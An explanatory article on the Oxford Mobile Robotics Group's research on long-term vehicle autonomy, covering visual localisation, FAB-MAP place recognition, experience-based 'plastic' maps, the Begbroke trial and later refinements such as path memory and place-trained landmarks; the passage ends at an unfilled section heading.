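# Long-Term Autonomy and Perception Failure: The Research of Oxford's Mobile Robotics Group

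## The Oxford group and the problem of a changing world

The Mobile Robotics Group, part of the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford, has worked since 2005 on vehicles that navigate on their own. In the 2010s it put much of its effort into long-term autonomy, the problem of keeping a robot working for months or years as its surroundings change. A short demonstration does not reveal this problem, because a car that follows a road well in June may fail on the same road in November, when the leaves are down, the tarmac is wet and someone has put up scaffolding. Some of the group worked on maps that stay usable despite such changes. Others assumed that sensing would sometimes fail whatever the map, and tried to make the robot predict when.

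### People, vehicles and money

Paul Newman led the group from its beginning. He took a doctorate in autonomous navigation in Sydney, then worked in the subsea navigation industry and at MIT before returning to Oxford in 2003, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's biography page, *Paul Newman*. Ingmar Posner, who came to lead the group alongside him, worked on perception. Pembroke College's *Pioneering Robotic Car Technology* describes Posner's field as machine learning, particularly semantic mapping, which means labelling the things on a map by what they are. The University of Oxford's *Mobile Robotics Group* page sums up the subject as "where am I and what surrounds me?" Very roughly, Newman's papers deal with the first question and Posner's with the second.

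The group grew into the Oxford Robotics Institute, probably in 2016. The University of Oxford's *Creating vehicles that drive themselves* gives 2017, but its *Jenkin lecture and Alumni Weekend 2026* advertises a talk for the institute's tenth anniversary, and a doctoral thesis dated August 2016 already mentions the institute by name. The Mobile Robotics Group is still one of several groups inside the institute. Newman now leads it with Daniele De Martini, as the group's *Daniele De Martini* page records, and Posner runs a separate Applied AI Lab. The group now uses radar as well as cameras and lasers, partly because its long wavelength lets it pass through dust and snow, as De Martini (2024) explained in *What we do at MRG*. In November 2014 Newman and Posner founded a company, Oxbotica (now Oxa), to sell the group's technology, as Oxford University Innovation (2014) announced.

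The Wildcat, a modified Bowler off-roader, arrived in late 2010 and became the group's main survey platform, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Survey* page. The RobotCar was a 2012 Nissan LEAF electric car that the group fitted with small cameras, lasers and a computer in the boot. When Oxford showed it to the press in 2013, an iPad on the dashboard offered to take over on familiar stretches of route. The driver touched the screen to accept and tapped the brake to take back control. Newman's ambition was that "all cars can drive themselves some of the time", according to the University of Oxford's *Robot electric car shows off iPad 'auto drive'*. He estimated that the prototype navigation system cost about £5,000 and wanted to bring that down to £100, which helps to explain the group's interest in cameras.

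Sources disagree on when the RobotCar first drove itself on a public road. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Nissan Leaf RobotCar autonomous vehicle*, gives 13 June 2013, while the Mobile Robotics Group gives 2014. Pembroke College's article, written after the government announced that it would open public roads to driverless cars from January 2015, describes the car as still driving itself only on private roads, which fits the 2014 date better. People also drove the car manually through central Oxford for a year, and those drives became the RobotCar dataset.

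The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, provided most of the money, first through a fellowship for Newman and then through a £5 million programme grant, reported in The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*. BAE Systems and Nissan backed the vehicles.

### How a car finds its position with a camera

In *Research in Mobile Robotics*, an early article for general readers, Newman pointed out that GPS does not work underground, under water or inside buildings and is "pretty flaky" in built-up areas. GPS also gives a car no information about what is around it. So the car has to compare what its sensors pick up now with data it stored earlier. Working out where the robot is relative to a stored map is called localisation, and a program that does it is a localiser.

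Linegar's 2016 thesis, *Vision-Only Localisation Under Extreme Appearance Change*, which Newman supervised, sets out the procedure for a camera. The car carries a stereo camera, which has two lenses a fixed distance apart. In each image, a program picks out corners, small spots where the brightness changes sharply, such as the corner of a window frame. It finds the same corner in the left and right images and measures the sideways shift between them. In the standard geometry, the distance to the corner is $Z = fb/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the gap between the lenses and $d$ the sideways shift in pixels. Distant corners hardly shift, so the estimates of their distance are poor.

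A landmark is a corner with a known 3D position. Along with the position, the program stores a descriptor, a short code for the pattern of brightness around the corner, so that it can find the same landmark in another image. The descriptor Linegar used for tracking motion is a string of bits, and two such descriptors match if few of their bits differ.

With landmarks in hand, the car can estimate its own motion from one frame to the next. This is visual odometry. The program matches the corners in the newest image to the landmarks from the image before, and looks for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that best explain where the landmarks have gone. In its simplest form it minimises

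$$\sum_i \lVert u_i - \pi(R x_i + t) \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the old 3D position of landmark $i$, $u_i$ is the pixel where the camera sees it now, and $\pi$ is the function that projects a 3D point onto the image. Some matches will be wrong, and some will sit on moving buses. Before the final fit, the program therefore tries many small random subsets of the matches, works out the motion that each implies, and keeps the motion that the largest number of matches agree with. It throws the rest out.

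Localisation is nearly the same calculation as visual odometry, except that the landmarks come from a map instead of the previous frame. The map can simply be a chain of images from an earlier drive, each with its landmarks, joined by the motions that visual odometry measured between them. The chain doesn't have to fit into one accurate plan of the city. Linegar compares this to a person driving between two towns, who needs to know which road connects them and where the kerb is, but not exact coordinates.

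### Recognising a place

Visual odometry only adds up steps, so its errors add up too. Newman's early article describes a similar problem in a laser-built map of a corridor loop about 100 m long. The robot picked up a small angular error going through swing doors, and by the time it had completed the loop, its map showed two corridors that did not meet. Matching two camera images of the same poster, taken at very different times, showed that the robot had been there before, so the mapping program could close the loop.

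That step is place recognition, or loop closure. *Visual place recognition* (Lowry, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2016), a survey Newman co-wrote, defines the task as deciding whether an image shows a place already seen. A localiser needs this when it starts up and whenever it loses track of its position, because the matching described above works only if the program already has a rough position in the map.

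The group's best-known method for it is FAB-MAP, by Cummins and Newman (2008), in *FAB-MAP*. It treats an image as a bag of words. A "word" here is a type of small image patch, learned beforehand by sorting many patches into groups: one word might cover the top-left corners of windows, another the crosspieces. The program reduces an image to a list of which words are present and discards where in the picture they were. Each place in the map has its own set of probabilities for the things that produce those words, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new image $Z$ came from place $L_i$:

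$$p(L_i \mid Z) = \frac{p(Z \mid L_i)\, p(L_i)}{p(Z)}$$

The denominator, $p(Z)$, is the probability of getting such an image anywhere, including places the robot has never visited. FAB-MAP estimates it by sampling from a set of training images. If brick walls are common in the set, a match between two brick walls is weak evidence that they are the same place. Estimating $p(Z)$ this way lets FAB-MAP deal with perceptual aliasing, the problem that different places can look alike, and lets the robot conclude that it is somewhere new.

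Words that come from the same object, such as the corners and crosspieces of a window, tend to appear together, so counting each as separate evidence would overstate the case for a match. Cummins and Newman linked each word to the one other word that best predicts it. For one cluster of window parts, the linked model gave a probability of appearing together 4,778 times higher than a model that treated the parts as independent.

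Cummins and Newman tested FAB-MAP on two outdoor routes of about 2 km each. One was New College, with its cloister of identical arches, and the other was a city-centre loop on a windy, sunny day, with traffic and moving shadows. When it accepted only matches with a probability of at least 0.99, FAB-MAP reported no false matches on either route (100% precision). It found 48% of the true matches at New College and 37% in the city centre (its recall). This recall is enough because a car passing through a place it has visited before takes many images there and needs only a few to match. They insisted on high precision because a single false loop closure can distort a map beyond repair. A year later, Cummins and Newman (2009), in *Highly scalable appearance-only SLAM*, ran a faster version over a 1,000 km drive.

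### When the place looks different

All of this depends on a landmark producing much the same descriptor on a later day, and outdoors it often does not. Churchill and Newman, in *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2012), give the example of a tree, on which a camera picks up different details in winter than in summer. A road also looks different when it is wet at noon than when it is dry at dawn. Researchers call this appearance change, and it can be caused by light, weather, season or building work.

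Descriptors tolerate some change, but Linegar concludes from the literature that the popular ones cope with mild indoor variation and fail in the extremes found outdoors. Paul Furgale and Timothy Barfoot had driven a rover over 32 km of the Canadian High Arctic by matching images to a recorded route. Even there, without traffic or construction, the matching was fragile when the time of day changed.

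Shadows are especially awkward. Their edges on tarmac are sharp and high in contrast, so the program detects corners on them. This is fine for visual odometry, because the shadow will still be there a fraction of a second later. Churchill and Newman found that shadows under overhanging trees helped the odometry but were useless on the next visit, because the same pattern never appeared again. A car park caused a different problem, because the parked cars changed daily. They thought a laser scanner would be less affected by the sun but would cope with the parked cars no better than a camera.

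This is in some tension with Newman's remark to the press a year later that the RobotCar could rely on familiar structures "because our cities don't change very quickly". Both can be true, because the shape of a street, which lasers measure, changes slowly, while its appearance to a camera can change within an hour. The group's main answer for cameras was to store several visits to the same place, each of which it called an experience, instead of looking for one correct picture.

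### Two ways to fail, and the idea to test

Losing position is only one way a car's perception can fail. Linegar lists three things an autonomous vehicle has to do: find out where it is, identify the obstacles and free space around it, and choose a safe action. The first two can fail independently, so a car may locate itself to within centimetres and still fail to detect the cyclist in front of it.

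Localisers and object detectors also fail for different reasons. A localiser compares what it sees with a record of the same place, so it performs worse when that place has changed. An object detector learns from labelled images, mostly of other places, and performs worse when it meets something those images did not include. A gap between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. More training data narrows the gap, but no training set covers every street in every kind of weather, and none can include next year's streets.

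FAB-MAP's training images contained no railings, so the program had not learned that the parts of a railing always appear together. Given images of railings in two different places, it treated each part as separate evidence and gave a high probability that the places were the same. The probability was below 0.99, so the false match was not added to the map. Unfamiliar data does not always cause such errors, though. In a preliminary test, Cummins and Newman ran the program, trained on outdoor images, on poor indoor footage from a hand-held camera. It found 46% of the true matches with no false ones, about as good as its outdoor performance. A robot that stopped whenever its surroundings were unfamiliar would have stopped there unnecessarily.

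The group proposed that a robot should be able to tell when its sensing cannot be trusted, and act on that. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues argued that precision and recall are not enough to evaluate a robot that makes critical decisions. Suppose two detectors each miss five pedestrians in a hundred. In those five cases, one reports low confidence and the other reports a clear road with near certainty. Their recall is identical, but only the first gives the car a reason to brake. Grimmett and colleagues used the term "introspection" for the property that distinguishes the first detector from the second.

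This can work only if there are detectable signs before a failure. A localiser matches fewer landmarks as it gets lost, so a falling count can serve as a warning. A classifier that sorts images into "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian" has no such count, and will return one of those two answers for any image. The warning also has to come early, because the RobotCar's fallback was a person in the driving seat, who would have very little time to react if the warning came at the same moment as the failure.

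## Building a map from repeated visits

In Churchill and Newman's method, a car drives a route and stores what its camera recorded. On later drives it looks for its position in that recording, and it stores a new one only where the search fails. Churchill and Newman called the collection of recordings a plastic map. The method became known as experience-based navigation, the title of Churchill's 2012 doctoral thesis. *Experience-based navigation for long-term localisation* (Churchill and Newman, 2013) is the journal version.

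Each stored recording, called an experience, is a chain of camera positions, one per stereo image, with their landmarks and the motions between them. Each motion consists of six numbers, three for the shift and three for the rotation. The chain has no coordinates on any wider map.

### What the program does at each image

Visual odometry runs for the whole drive, whether or not the car is on a road it has driven before. Most of its output goes to waste, and the program's job is to work out which parts to keep. For every new stereo image it goes through the same steps:

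1. Visual odometry estimates how far the car has moved since the last image and adds any new landmarks.
2. The program looks up which stored experiences cover this stretch of road and runs a separate localiser on each.
3. Each localiser tries to match the new image to the landmarks of its own experience, searching only around the position where it last succeeded. It returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it is lost.
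4. The program adds up the successes. If there are fewer than a set minimum, $N$, it starts saving the odometry output as a new experience, and it keeps saving until the count is back to $N$.

In symbols, the program saves image $F_k$ when

$$\sum_{j \in A} L_j(F_k) < N$$

where $A$ is the set of experiences that cover the current stretch and $L_j(F_k)$ is the 1 or 0 from the localiser on experience $j$.

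Suppose $N$ is 2 and the map holds two experiences of a lane, one from a dull morning and one from a bright one. On a third drive both localisers succeed at first, so the program saves nothing. Then the car passes under some trees and the dull-morning localiser fails. Only one localiser is now succeeding, so the program starts saving a new experience. After a hundred metres both succeed again and the program stops saving, leaving the map with a third experience that covers only that stretch. Over many drives, the map collects many experiences of stretches that change a lot and few of stable ones, without anyone having to mark which are which.

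A localiser reads the experience it runs on but adds nothing to it, and the program never alters an experience after saving it.

### When a localiser is lost

The rule depends on checking whether each localiser has succeeded. Churchill and Newman counted a localiser as successful only if it matched at least 5% of the landmarks it searched for and computed a distance between the last image and the current one that was within 15% of the distance from visual odometry.

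Take a localiser that searches for 400 landmarks. It needs 20 matches, so with 18 (4.5%) it is lost. With 22 (5.5%) it passes the landmark test. But suppose those 22 matches imply that the car has moved 1.30 m since the last image, while odometry gives 1.10 m. The difference is 0.20 m, or 18% of the odometry figure, so the localiser is lost after all. Anything between about 0.94 m and 1.26 m would have passed. (Real steps were shorter. In the group's trial the car moved about 0.27 m between images on average, which leaves a margin of roughly 4 cm.)

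The five per cent threshold is lenient, since a localiser can meet it with 380 of its 400 landmarks missing. The motion test partly compensates, because odometry doesn't use the map. If a few false matches happen to agree with each other, the motion they imply is unlikely to equal the motion that odometry measured.

Linegar's later version has four grounds for failure: the position calculation does not settle on an answer, the answer fits the landmarks badly, too few landmarks agree with it, or successive positions disagree with odometry. The last two are close to the original pair.

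### Linking experiences without a common map

A localiser can get lost for reasons as minor as a small detour or a high-sided van parked at the roadside, hiding the scene. A few seconds later the old experience would be useful again, but the localiser can't restart by itself, because it searches only around its last successful position and the car has moved on. Unless something restarts it, the program goes on saving a new record of a road it already has, which Newman and Churchill (2015) describe as needless in *Generating Navigation Data*, a patent application on the method.

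The experiences don't share a coordinate system, so the program can't restart a localiser simply by converting the position from one that is still working. Churchill and Newman instead linked the experiences through what they called places. When two localisers succeed on the same live image, the two stored camera positions they matched must show the same spot, and the program records the pair as a place. Suppose one image links a position in experience 1 to a position in experience 2, and a later image links that same position in experience 2 to one in experience 3. The program merges the two places because they share a position, which links experiences 1 and 3 although no image matched both. The program also creates a place whenever it starts saving, so that the beginning of the new experience is linked to the old ones.

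For each image, the program looks up the places that contain the currently matched positions. If one of those places also contains a position from an experience whose localiser isn't running, that localiser starts from that position. Lost localisers check the same places from time to time. The map therefore consists of separate experiences linked by the places they share.

Sometimes every localiser is lost at once because snow has fallen or the car has turned onto a new road. The program then saves everything until an outside method recognises a known place. Churchill and Newman suggested using FAB-MAP or a rough GPS reading for this.

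### Why the visits stay separate

Churchill and Newman rejected outright the alternative of a single map that takes in new landmarks on every visit: "We shall not force things to be coherent." Such a map would eventually have to hold landmarks from every condition the road can be in, most of them irrelevant to each other. The program would also have to match landmarks in the winter images to the same objects in the summer images, which is the same matching problem that made localisation fail in the first place. Linegar adds that merging summer and winter maps would not produce an autumn map, because a camera finds different landmarks in each season. Keeping the maps separate also has a practical benefit, since localisers that share nothing can run side by side on different processor cores.

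Another option is to keep one map and replace old landmarks with new ones. Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* how this goes wrong. The robot's estimate of its heading is never exact, so each new landmark goes into the map with a slight offset. On the next visit, the robot measures from those landmarks and adds another offset. These errors accumulate and can stay hidden for many drives. A single bad failure does more damage. If something blocks most of the view and the match comes out wrong, the program can store a whole batch of landmarks in positions that are wrong but consistent with each other. The plastic map avoids both problems because it never rewrites a saved experience.

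One drawback of keeping visits separate is that a plastic map can store an experience recorded at dusk but does not model time of day, so it cannot predict when dusk will return. Halodová and colleagues included a strategy modelled on Churchill and Newman's in a three-month test with a robot that followed a recorded path outdoors. They found that strategies which learned when changes recurred, and predicted which landmarks would be visible at a given time, did better than strategies that did not model change over time.

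Bürki, Dymczyk and colleagues (2018), in *Map Management for Efficient Long-Term Visual Localization in Outdoor Environments*, doubt that prediction of this kind works well outdoors, where changes often follow no cycle. They also object that experience maps, in their basic form, need ever more storage and computing. They instead put all visits into one coordinate system, which also makes it simpler to plan and follow a path. After each drive, their program localises the new images against the map. If the error is over 10 cm, it adds new landmarks and then trims the whole map back to a fixed number, 75,000 for a city route and 150,000 for a car park recorded over a year. If the error is smaller, it only records which existing landmarks the car saw, which helps it choose what to trim later. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNavMap*, likewise merge recordings from several sessions and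 devices and remove surplus ones.

This does not refute Churchill and Newman's argument about matching, since Bürki and colleagues' program still has to find some old landmarks in the new images before it can add to the map in the right position. If the scene has changed completely, the program fails too. But it does show that a map can hold many appearances of a place in one coordinate system, which the 2012 argument rather discounts.

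### The Begbroke trial

Churchill and Newman tested the method with the Wildcat at Begbroke Science Park, near Oxford. Over three months they drove it 53 times round a circuit of about 0.7 km, at different hours and in different weather, covering 37 km and collecting more than 136,000 stereo images. The first 47 drives followed an outer loop, and the last six followed an inner loop that shares part of the road. They measured what share of each drive's odometry output the program had to save. A high share means the localisers were lost for much of the drive.

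To simplify the trial, they let the outside method that rescues a completely lost car run only at 14 fixed points on each loop, about one every 50 m. The trial therefore did not test place recognition, and a car that got completely lost just after one of these points would keep saving new data until the next, even if its surroundings became familiar sooner.

To test whether the program needed several experiences, they ran it on each drive with only one other drive as its map, covering every possible pair. On average it had to save 65.8% of the drive again, and no single drive was a particularly good map for the others. The route explains part of this, because about a fifth of the pairs set the inner loop against the outer one. But even if those pairs had failed completely, the program would still have saved about 57% of the drive again in the remaining pairs. A map from one visit, which most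 navigation systems of the time relied on, left the car lost for more than half of the next trip on average.

With the full plastic map, the share of each drive that the program had to save fell roughly as one over the number of drives so far, apart from some jumps. Strong shadows caused failures early on, when the program first encountered them. Drives 35 to 38 took place as dusk fell, in light rain and with standing water on the road, and the program had to save a large part of each. It saved little or nothing over the next several drives, but the share jumped again when the drives moved to the inner loop.

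Churchill and Newman point out that the smooth part of the curve is partly due to luck, because the order of the drives was only one of 53! possible orders. They re-ran the program with the awkward drives first, starting with the ten that had required the most saving on the outer loop and the six on the inner loop. The share saved stayed high until drive 18 and then dropped sharply. So the program saves more whenever it meets an unfamiliar condition, and the share saved declines smoothly only if those conditions are spread out across the drives.

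Churchill and Newman found that sunshine was harder for the program than cloud when they ran it on the overcast and sunny drives separately, leaving out the dusk and inner-loop drives. In overcast weather, it soon had enough experiences to cope. On the sunny drives, the share of each drive it saved also fell but levelled off slightly higher, which they attributed to shadows. Shadows move all day and change angle through the year. Linegar doubts that any number of stored visits could cover every position they take, and later work at Oxford tried to deal with shadows in the image itself.

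On the first inner-loop drive, the localisers kept their position for about 1,300 images, until the Wildcat turned onto the new road. The program then saved 943 images, about 250 m of driving, before the rescue signal fired. On the familiar stretches, an average of seven localisers succeeded at once, and each image took an average of 53 ms to process. This was fast enough to run on the vehicle at 15 images a second, which allows 67 ms per image, although some images took longer. The Wildcat's computer could run 16 processes in parallel. Churchill and Newman chose a landmark descriptor that an ordinary processor can match quickly, because a computer with one or two graphics chips could not have served that many localisers at once.

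In 2017 the group's spin-out company, Oxbotica, demonstrated driving on and off road with only low-cost stereo cameras for localisation and navigation. The work was for the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a British government funder, whose *Experience Based Localisation* (2019) gives the method as its basis. Maddern, Pascoe and Newman applied the idea to lidar in *Leveraging Experience for Large-Scale LIDAR Localisation in Changing Cities*. They matched laser scans to several earlier 3D maps, each of which the group had collected during normal driving in different conditions.

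### Searching for links between drives

In the original method, places form only while the car is driving and only where two localisers succeed together. If today's route leaves out the car park, the program learns nothing new about how yesterday's car-park experience connects to the others. Later in 2012, in *Continually Improving Large Scale Long Term Visual Navigation of a Vehicle*, Churchill and Newman added a step that runs between outings and looks for the missing links by searching the stored data for positions that show the same spot. They called it an "introspective process", but unlike introspection as Grimmett and colleagues use the term, it doesn't estimate how reliable the car's perception is.

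For each camera position in a new experience, the program uses GPS to find the nearest position in every older experience. It then checks each GPS match by using image matching to compute the distance from the new position to each old position in a run around the match (25 on either side, according to the patent application, or about 7 m at the trial's average spacing). If the distance shrinks and then grows again within that run, the car did pass the spot, and the program links the new position to the closest old one. If the smallest distance is at either end of the run, the program makes no link.

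Churchill and Newman re-ran the Begbroke drives with four ways of making links. The figures are the share of all odometry output that the program stored over the 53 drives, so lower is better.

| How the program makes links | $N = 1$ | $N = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start of each experience | 34.93% | 43.95% |
| While driving (the original method) | 23.35% | 26.48% |
| Between drives, from GPS alone | 19.89% | 24.33% |
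| Between drives, from GPS checked by image matching | 17.05% | 21.16% |

The image-checked links cut the saved data by 27% for $N = 1$ and by 20% for $N = 2$, compared with the original method. Links from GPS alone did less well, probably because GPS readings taken months apart drift relative to each other and some links joined the wrong spots. The improvement didn't hold on every drive. The original method had saved more data than it needed on the early drives, and the extra data helped on some later ones.

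A surprising amount depends on the links rather than on the images. With links only at the start of each experience, a localiser that gets lost cannot recover, and the program stores 50% more than the original method for $N = 1$. Many of the failures in the trial therefore occurred because the car could not find the right part of its record of the road, even though that record was usable.

Good links also let the program be more cautious, by requiring more working localisers, without saving much more. The patent application includes a slightly different set of runs, with $N$ up to 3. With places made while driving, the program saved 23.81% when it needed one working localiser and 28.43% when it needed three. Without places to restart lost localisers, the same change raised the figure from 35.61% to 48.53%.

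### The cost of learning by failing

A plastic map improves only after the car has been lost. The car has to get lost for at least part of its first drive in sunshine, at dusk or in snow before the map contains anything to help with the second. Linegar remarks that no number of rainy visits will help with the first sunny one. While it is lost, the car has only visual odometry to go on. This didn't matter at Begbroke, where people were driving, but when a car that steers by the map gets lost, somebody has to take over, and the method gives no warning. Predicting when the car will get lost became a separate line of research.

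The share of a drive that the program saves is a poor guide to how serious these moments are. Linegar compares two vehicles that each travel 1 km. One loses its position five times for 20 m, and the other once for 100 m. Both are lost for 10% of the way, but odometry can carry a car over 20 m far more safely than over 100 m. Linegar therefore measures failure by distance,

$$p(x > X) = \frac{\sum_{d_i > X} d_i}{y}$$

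where the $d_i$ are the lengths of the individual failures and $y$ is the total distance driven. With $X$ set to 50 m, the vehicle with five short failures scores 0 and the one with a single long failure scores 0.1. The Begbroke figures can't be converted into this form without the length of each gap.

In the car park at Begbroke, the program kept saving new experiences because the parked cars changed from day to day, making earlier experiences of little use. Churchill and Newman argued that they didn't need to delete any, because the program stores an experience only when the existing ones fall short, so each captures a distinct appearance of the road. That is reasonable for different weather, which will return, but the program also permanently keeps arrangements of parked cars that probably won't recur.

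The saving rule also creates a new experience whatever the cause of the failure. Churchill and Newman assumed that a localiser fails because what was there before is gone, but it may also fail because the car is in a different part of the road. Linegar expects landmark matching to work up to about 1 m either side of the recorded path in ideal conditions, and less when the appearance has changed as well. A driver who moves over to pass a parked lorry can therefore trigger a new experience of a street that has not changed. The map then covers the new line too, but it has one more experience to store.

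A localiser that is wrong but passes both tests is more worrying for safety. In a long building with identical bays, for example, a localiser might match the live image to the bay next to the right one. Plenty of landmarks would match because the bays look the same. The motion test would also pass, because it compares steps rather than positions, and the localiser would move along the wall at the right speed, one bay out. Requiring two successes doesn't help much, since the program counts successes without checking that they agree on where the car is. It would even record the right bay and the wrong one as a single place. The harm is limited because the stored experiences stay intact, and a localiser that starts from a false link will often fail the landmark test and stop.

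The Begbroke trial could not have revealed such errors, because Churchill and Newman checked their odometry against the vehicle's inertial navigation system but did not check the localisers' positions against any ground truth. An undetected error would have improved the result, because a localiser that wrongly reports success stops the program from saving.

Then there is the size of the map. Churchill and Newman concluded that the number of experiences "tends to a constant", but their own decay rate implies something weaker. If the $n$th drive adds $1/n$ of a route, the total after $n$ drives is

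$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

which never stops growing. It does grow very slowly, to about 4.6 routes' worth of data after 53 drives and 7.5 after a thousand. The real total at Begbroke was higher. The original method saved 23.35% of 53 drives with $N = 1$, or about 12 routes' worth, and the dusk drives and the inner loop account for some of the difference. Storage on that scale is no great burden, but the localisers are, because every experience that covers the current stretch needs one. Sixteen parallel processes were enough for a science park over three months. For a city over several years the car has to choose which experiences to try first, the problem that Linegar, Churchill and Newman (2015), in *Work Smart, Not Hard*, took up.

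## Choosing which stored visits to use, and coping with changed light

Every experience that covers a stretch of road adds to the matching a localiser could do before the next image arrives. On a smaller computer than the Wildcat's, a bigger map can therefore make the car worse at finding its position. Linegar and colleagues ran a localiser on two processor cores and measured how often the car drove more than 10 m without a successful match. This happened more often as they added experiences, even though the route stayed the same length and the map covered more conditions, because the localiser ran out of time before it reached an experience that would have matched.

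The group worked on two remedies. One was to try the stored visits in a better order. The other was to make each visit useful in more kinds of light and weather, so that the map needs fewer visits.

### Trying the likeliest experiences first

For each new image, the program lists the stored camera positions near the car's estimated position. On one lap of Begbroke, the list held dozens of candidates in places, and only a small share of them would have matched. The localiser can test one candidate per core in each matching round, so its limit is the number of cores times the number of rounds that fit between two images. With two cores and one round, it can test two candidates.

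Trying the nearest stored experiences first works tolerably well, because corner matching suffers when the viewpoint shifts, but this order ignores the weather and will include snowy experiences in July. Linegar and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by a simple measure of image similarity, which was not accurate enough in the time available. They did not want to thin out the map, because rainy experiences are still worth keeping after two weeks without rain.

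They used the car's own history instead. Whenever the localiser moves from one matched position in the map to another, the program stores a link between the two. The links from one outing form a path, and the collection of paths is called path memory. On a sunny outing the localiser mostly matches sunny experiences, so the path links those together without anyone having to label the weather.

On a later drive, the program scores each candidate $i$ by

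$$p(y=i \mid Z) \propto \pi_i \prod_j \theta_{ij}^{z_j}(1-\theta_{ij})^{1-z_j}$$

where $y=i$ means that candidate $i$ will match, and $z_j$ is 1 or 0 according to whether a recent attempt on stored position $j$ succeeded. The first factor, $\pi_i$, depends on how many past paths join the car's current match to candidate $i$. The second, $\theta_{ij}$, depends on how many join position $j$ to candidate $i$. The program adds one to every count, so that a lack of history never rules a candidate out, and then turns the counts into shares.

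Suppose there are two candidates, A from sunny drives and B from rainy ones. Three past outings joined the current match to A and one joined it to B, so $\pi$ is 4/6 for A and 2/6 for B. The car has also just tried two other positions. The first matched, and three outings had joined it to A and none to B. The second failed, and three outings had joined it to B and none to A. Each attempt multiplies A's score by 4/5 and B's by 1/5, so the failure counts as much as the success. A scores 4/6 × 4/5 × 4/5, about 0.43, and B scores 2/6 × 1/5 × 1/5, about 0.013, so the program tries A first.

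The product treats the recent attempts as independent, although neighbouring positions tend to succeed or fail together. This probably makes the scores too extreme, but the program uses them only to sort the list.

Linegar and colleagues tested the ranking on 206 km of recordings: laps of Begbroke in the RobotCar, a 7.6 km city route in the Wildcat, and a 2.2 km route cycled with a stereo camera on the handlebars. They built each map from four fifths of the drives and localised the rest against that fixed map. At Begbroke, with two cores, path memory cut the chance of driving more than 10 m without a match by a factor of five compared with nearest-first. With half the cores, it did about as well as nearest-first. Computing the scores never took more than half a millisecond.

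The advantage shrinks as cores are added, since a computer that can try every candidate doesn't need a good ranking. On the Wildcat's route the two rankings performed equally well at about six cores, because the car had driven there fewer times and the map held fewer alternatives. Path memory therefore saves computation but doesn't help on a road whose present appearance is missing from the map. Its mistakes are fairly harmless. A bad ranking wastes attempts and can leave the localiser reporting that it is lost, but can't by itself produce a wrong position.

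### Sharing experiences across a fleet

A car that learns only from its own drives will get lost in its first snow, even if another car drove the same street in snow an hour earlier. In *Checkout My Map*, Gadd and Newman (2016) had each robot send its map to a central server between outings. The server replays the robot's stored images against its own map and adds only the stretches where localisation fails, so ten cars that drive the same street on the same overcast afternoon add little.

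Gadd and Newman tested this on a month of RobotCar laps at Begbroke, about 100 km, by dividing the recordings into groups and treating each group as a separate robot. Building the groups' maps in parallel and merging them took 3.6 hours, compared with 12.4 hours for one program processing the drives in order, and the merged map had a third fewer stored positions. On drives held back for testing, the car was without a position 22% of the time with the merged map and 32% with the ordinary one. They had expected the merged map to match the ordinary one at best. They attributed the difference to single bad matches, which can corrupt the links around them and then affect everything the program adds afterwards, and which do less damage when maps are built separately and then merged.

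The server can send back only some of the stored experiences. When it sent each robot only those recorded within three hours of its departure time, the robots stored about 80% of the full map. When it also kept only the most used half of the paths, that fell to 75% for one robot and 67% for the other. As a result, the longest stretches without a position grew slightly. Time of day is a rough proxy for light, and Gadd and Newman acknowledge that it doesn't account for season or building work.

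The two robots were the same car with the same camera. Linegar began to test the harder case of different vehicles by localising a Range Rover in a map from the Nissan LEAF. The Range Rover's camera sat about 40 cm higher and pointed 7 degrees further down. He had too little data to say how reliably this worked.

### Landmarks trained for one place

The other remedy starts with landmarks that last better than corners. McManus (2014), in *Learning Place-Dependant Features For Long-Term Vision-Based Localisation*, objected to using the same corner detector everywhere when the robot already knows the road. He trained detectors for larger things peculiar to each spot, such as a window, a sign or the outline of a tree. These detectors worked across seasons and from night to day, with some loss of precision, but training them needed many drives past the same spot.

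*Made to Measure* (Linegar, Churchill and Newman, 2016) reduced the training data to one drive. The program slides a window across an image and, for each position of the window, trains a small classifier to score that patch high and the rest of the image low. Most of these detectors are useless, so the program runs them all on images taken within 1 m and works out where in space each detected patch would have to be. A patch of plain road or sky gives inconsistent positions, and the program discards its detector. It retrains the remaining detectors on the several views it now has of each patch, then runs them on images up to 5 m away. This removes, for example, a detector for one lamp post that also responds to the next. Between 100 and 300 detectors usually remain for each place.

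Training took about 15 seconds per place on a 16-core machine. At one place per metre, a 10 km route would take about 42 hours, although graphics processors would shorten that considerably.

The group compared the new landmarks with ordinary corners on 22 drives round a 10 km route in central Oxford, 205 km in all, over six months that included snow, rain and night. Each drive served in turn as the only map for the other 21. The figures are the share of the route that fell in stretches of more than 20 m with no position estimate.

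| Drives used | Ordinary corners | Place-trained landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 50.9% | 20.8% |
| Daytime only | 37.9% | 8.5% |
| Night only | 46.8% | 21.2% |
| Cloudy only | 29.7% | 1.8% |
| Sunny only | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Cloudy map, any daytime drive | 33.3% | 5.5% |

The sixfold improvement that Linegar and colleagues lead with comes from the last row, which leaves out the night drives and uses the most favourable maps. Over all conditions, the improvement is about two and a half times. In the cloudy row, corner matching lost track of the car for nearly 30% of the route despite similar light and no shadows. Linegar and colleagues attribute this to drivers taking different lines along the road. So some failures that seem to be caused by weather are caused by differences in steering, and the larger patches help with both.

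A daytime map was nearly useless at night with either kind of landmark. A night-time map used by day failed on about 40% of the route with the new landmarks and about 90% with corners. Linegar and colleagues suggest that a map made at night contains less clutter because only the most distinctive things are visible, but they did not test this.

None of these percentages measures accuracy, because Linegar and colleagues, like Churchill and Newman before them, checked the matches only against visual odometry. The patches are also less precise than corners. One patch may contain a railing and the more distant house behind it, but the position calculation treats the patch as a single point. When the landmarks fail completely, their scores drop all over the image and the program finds too few to compute a position, so it can detect the failure.

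### Taking the sunlight out of the picture

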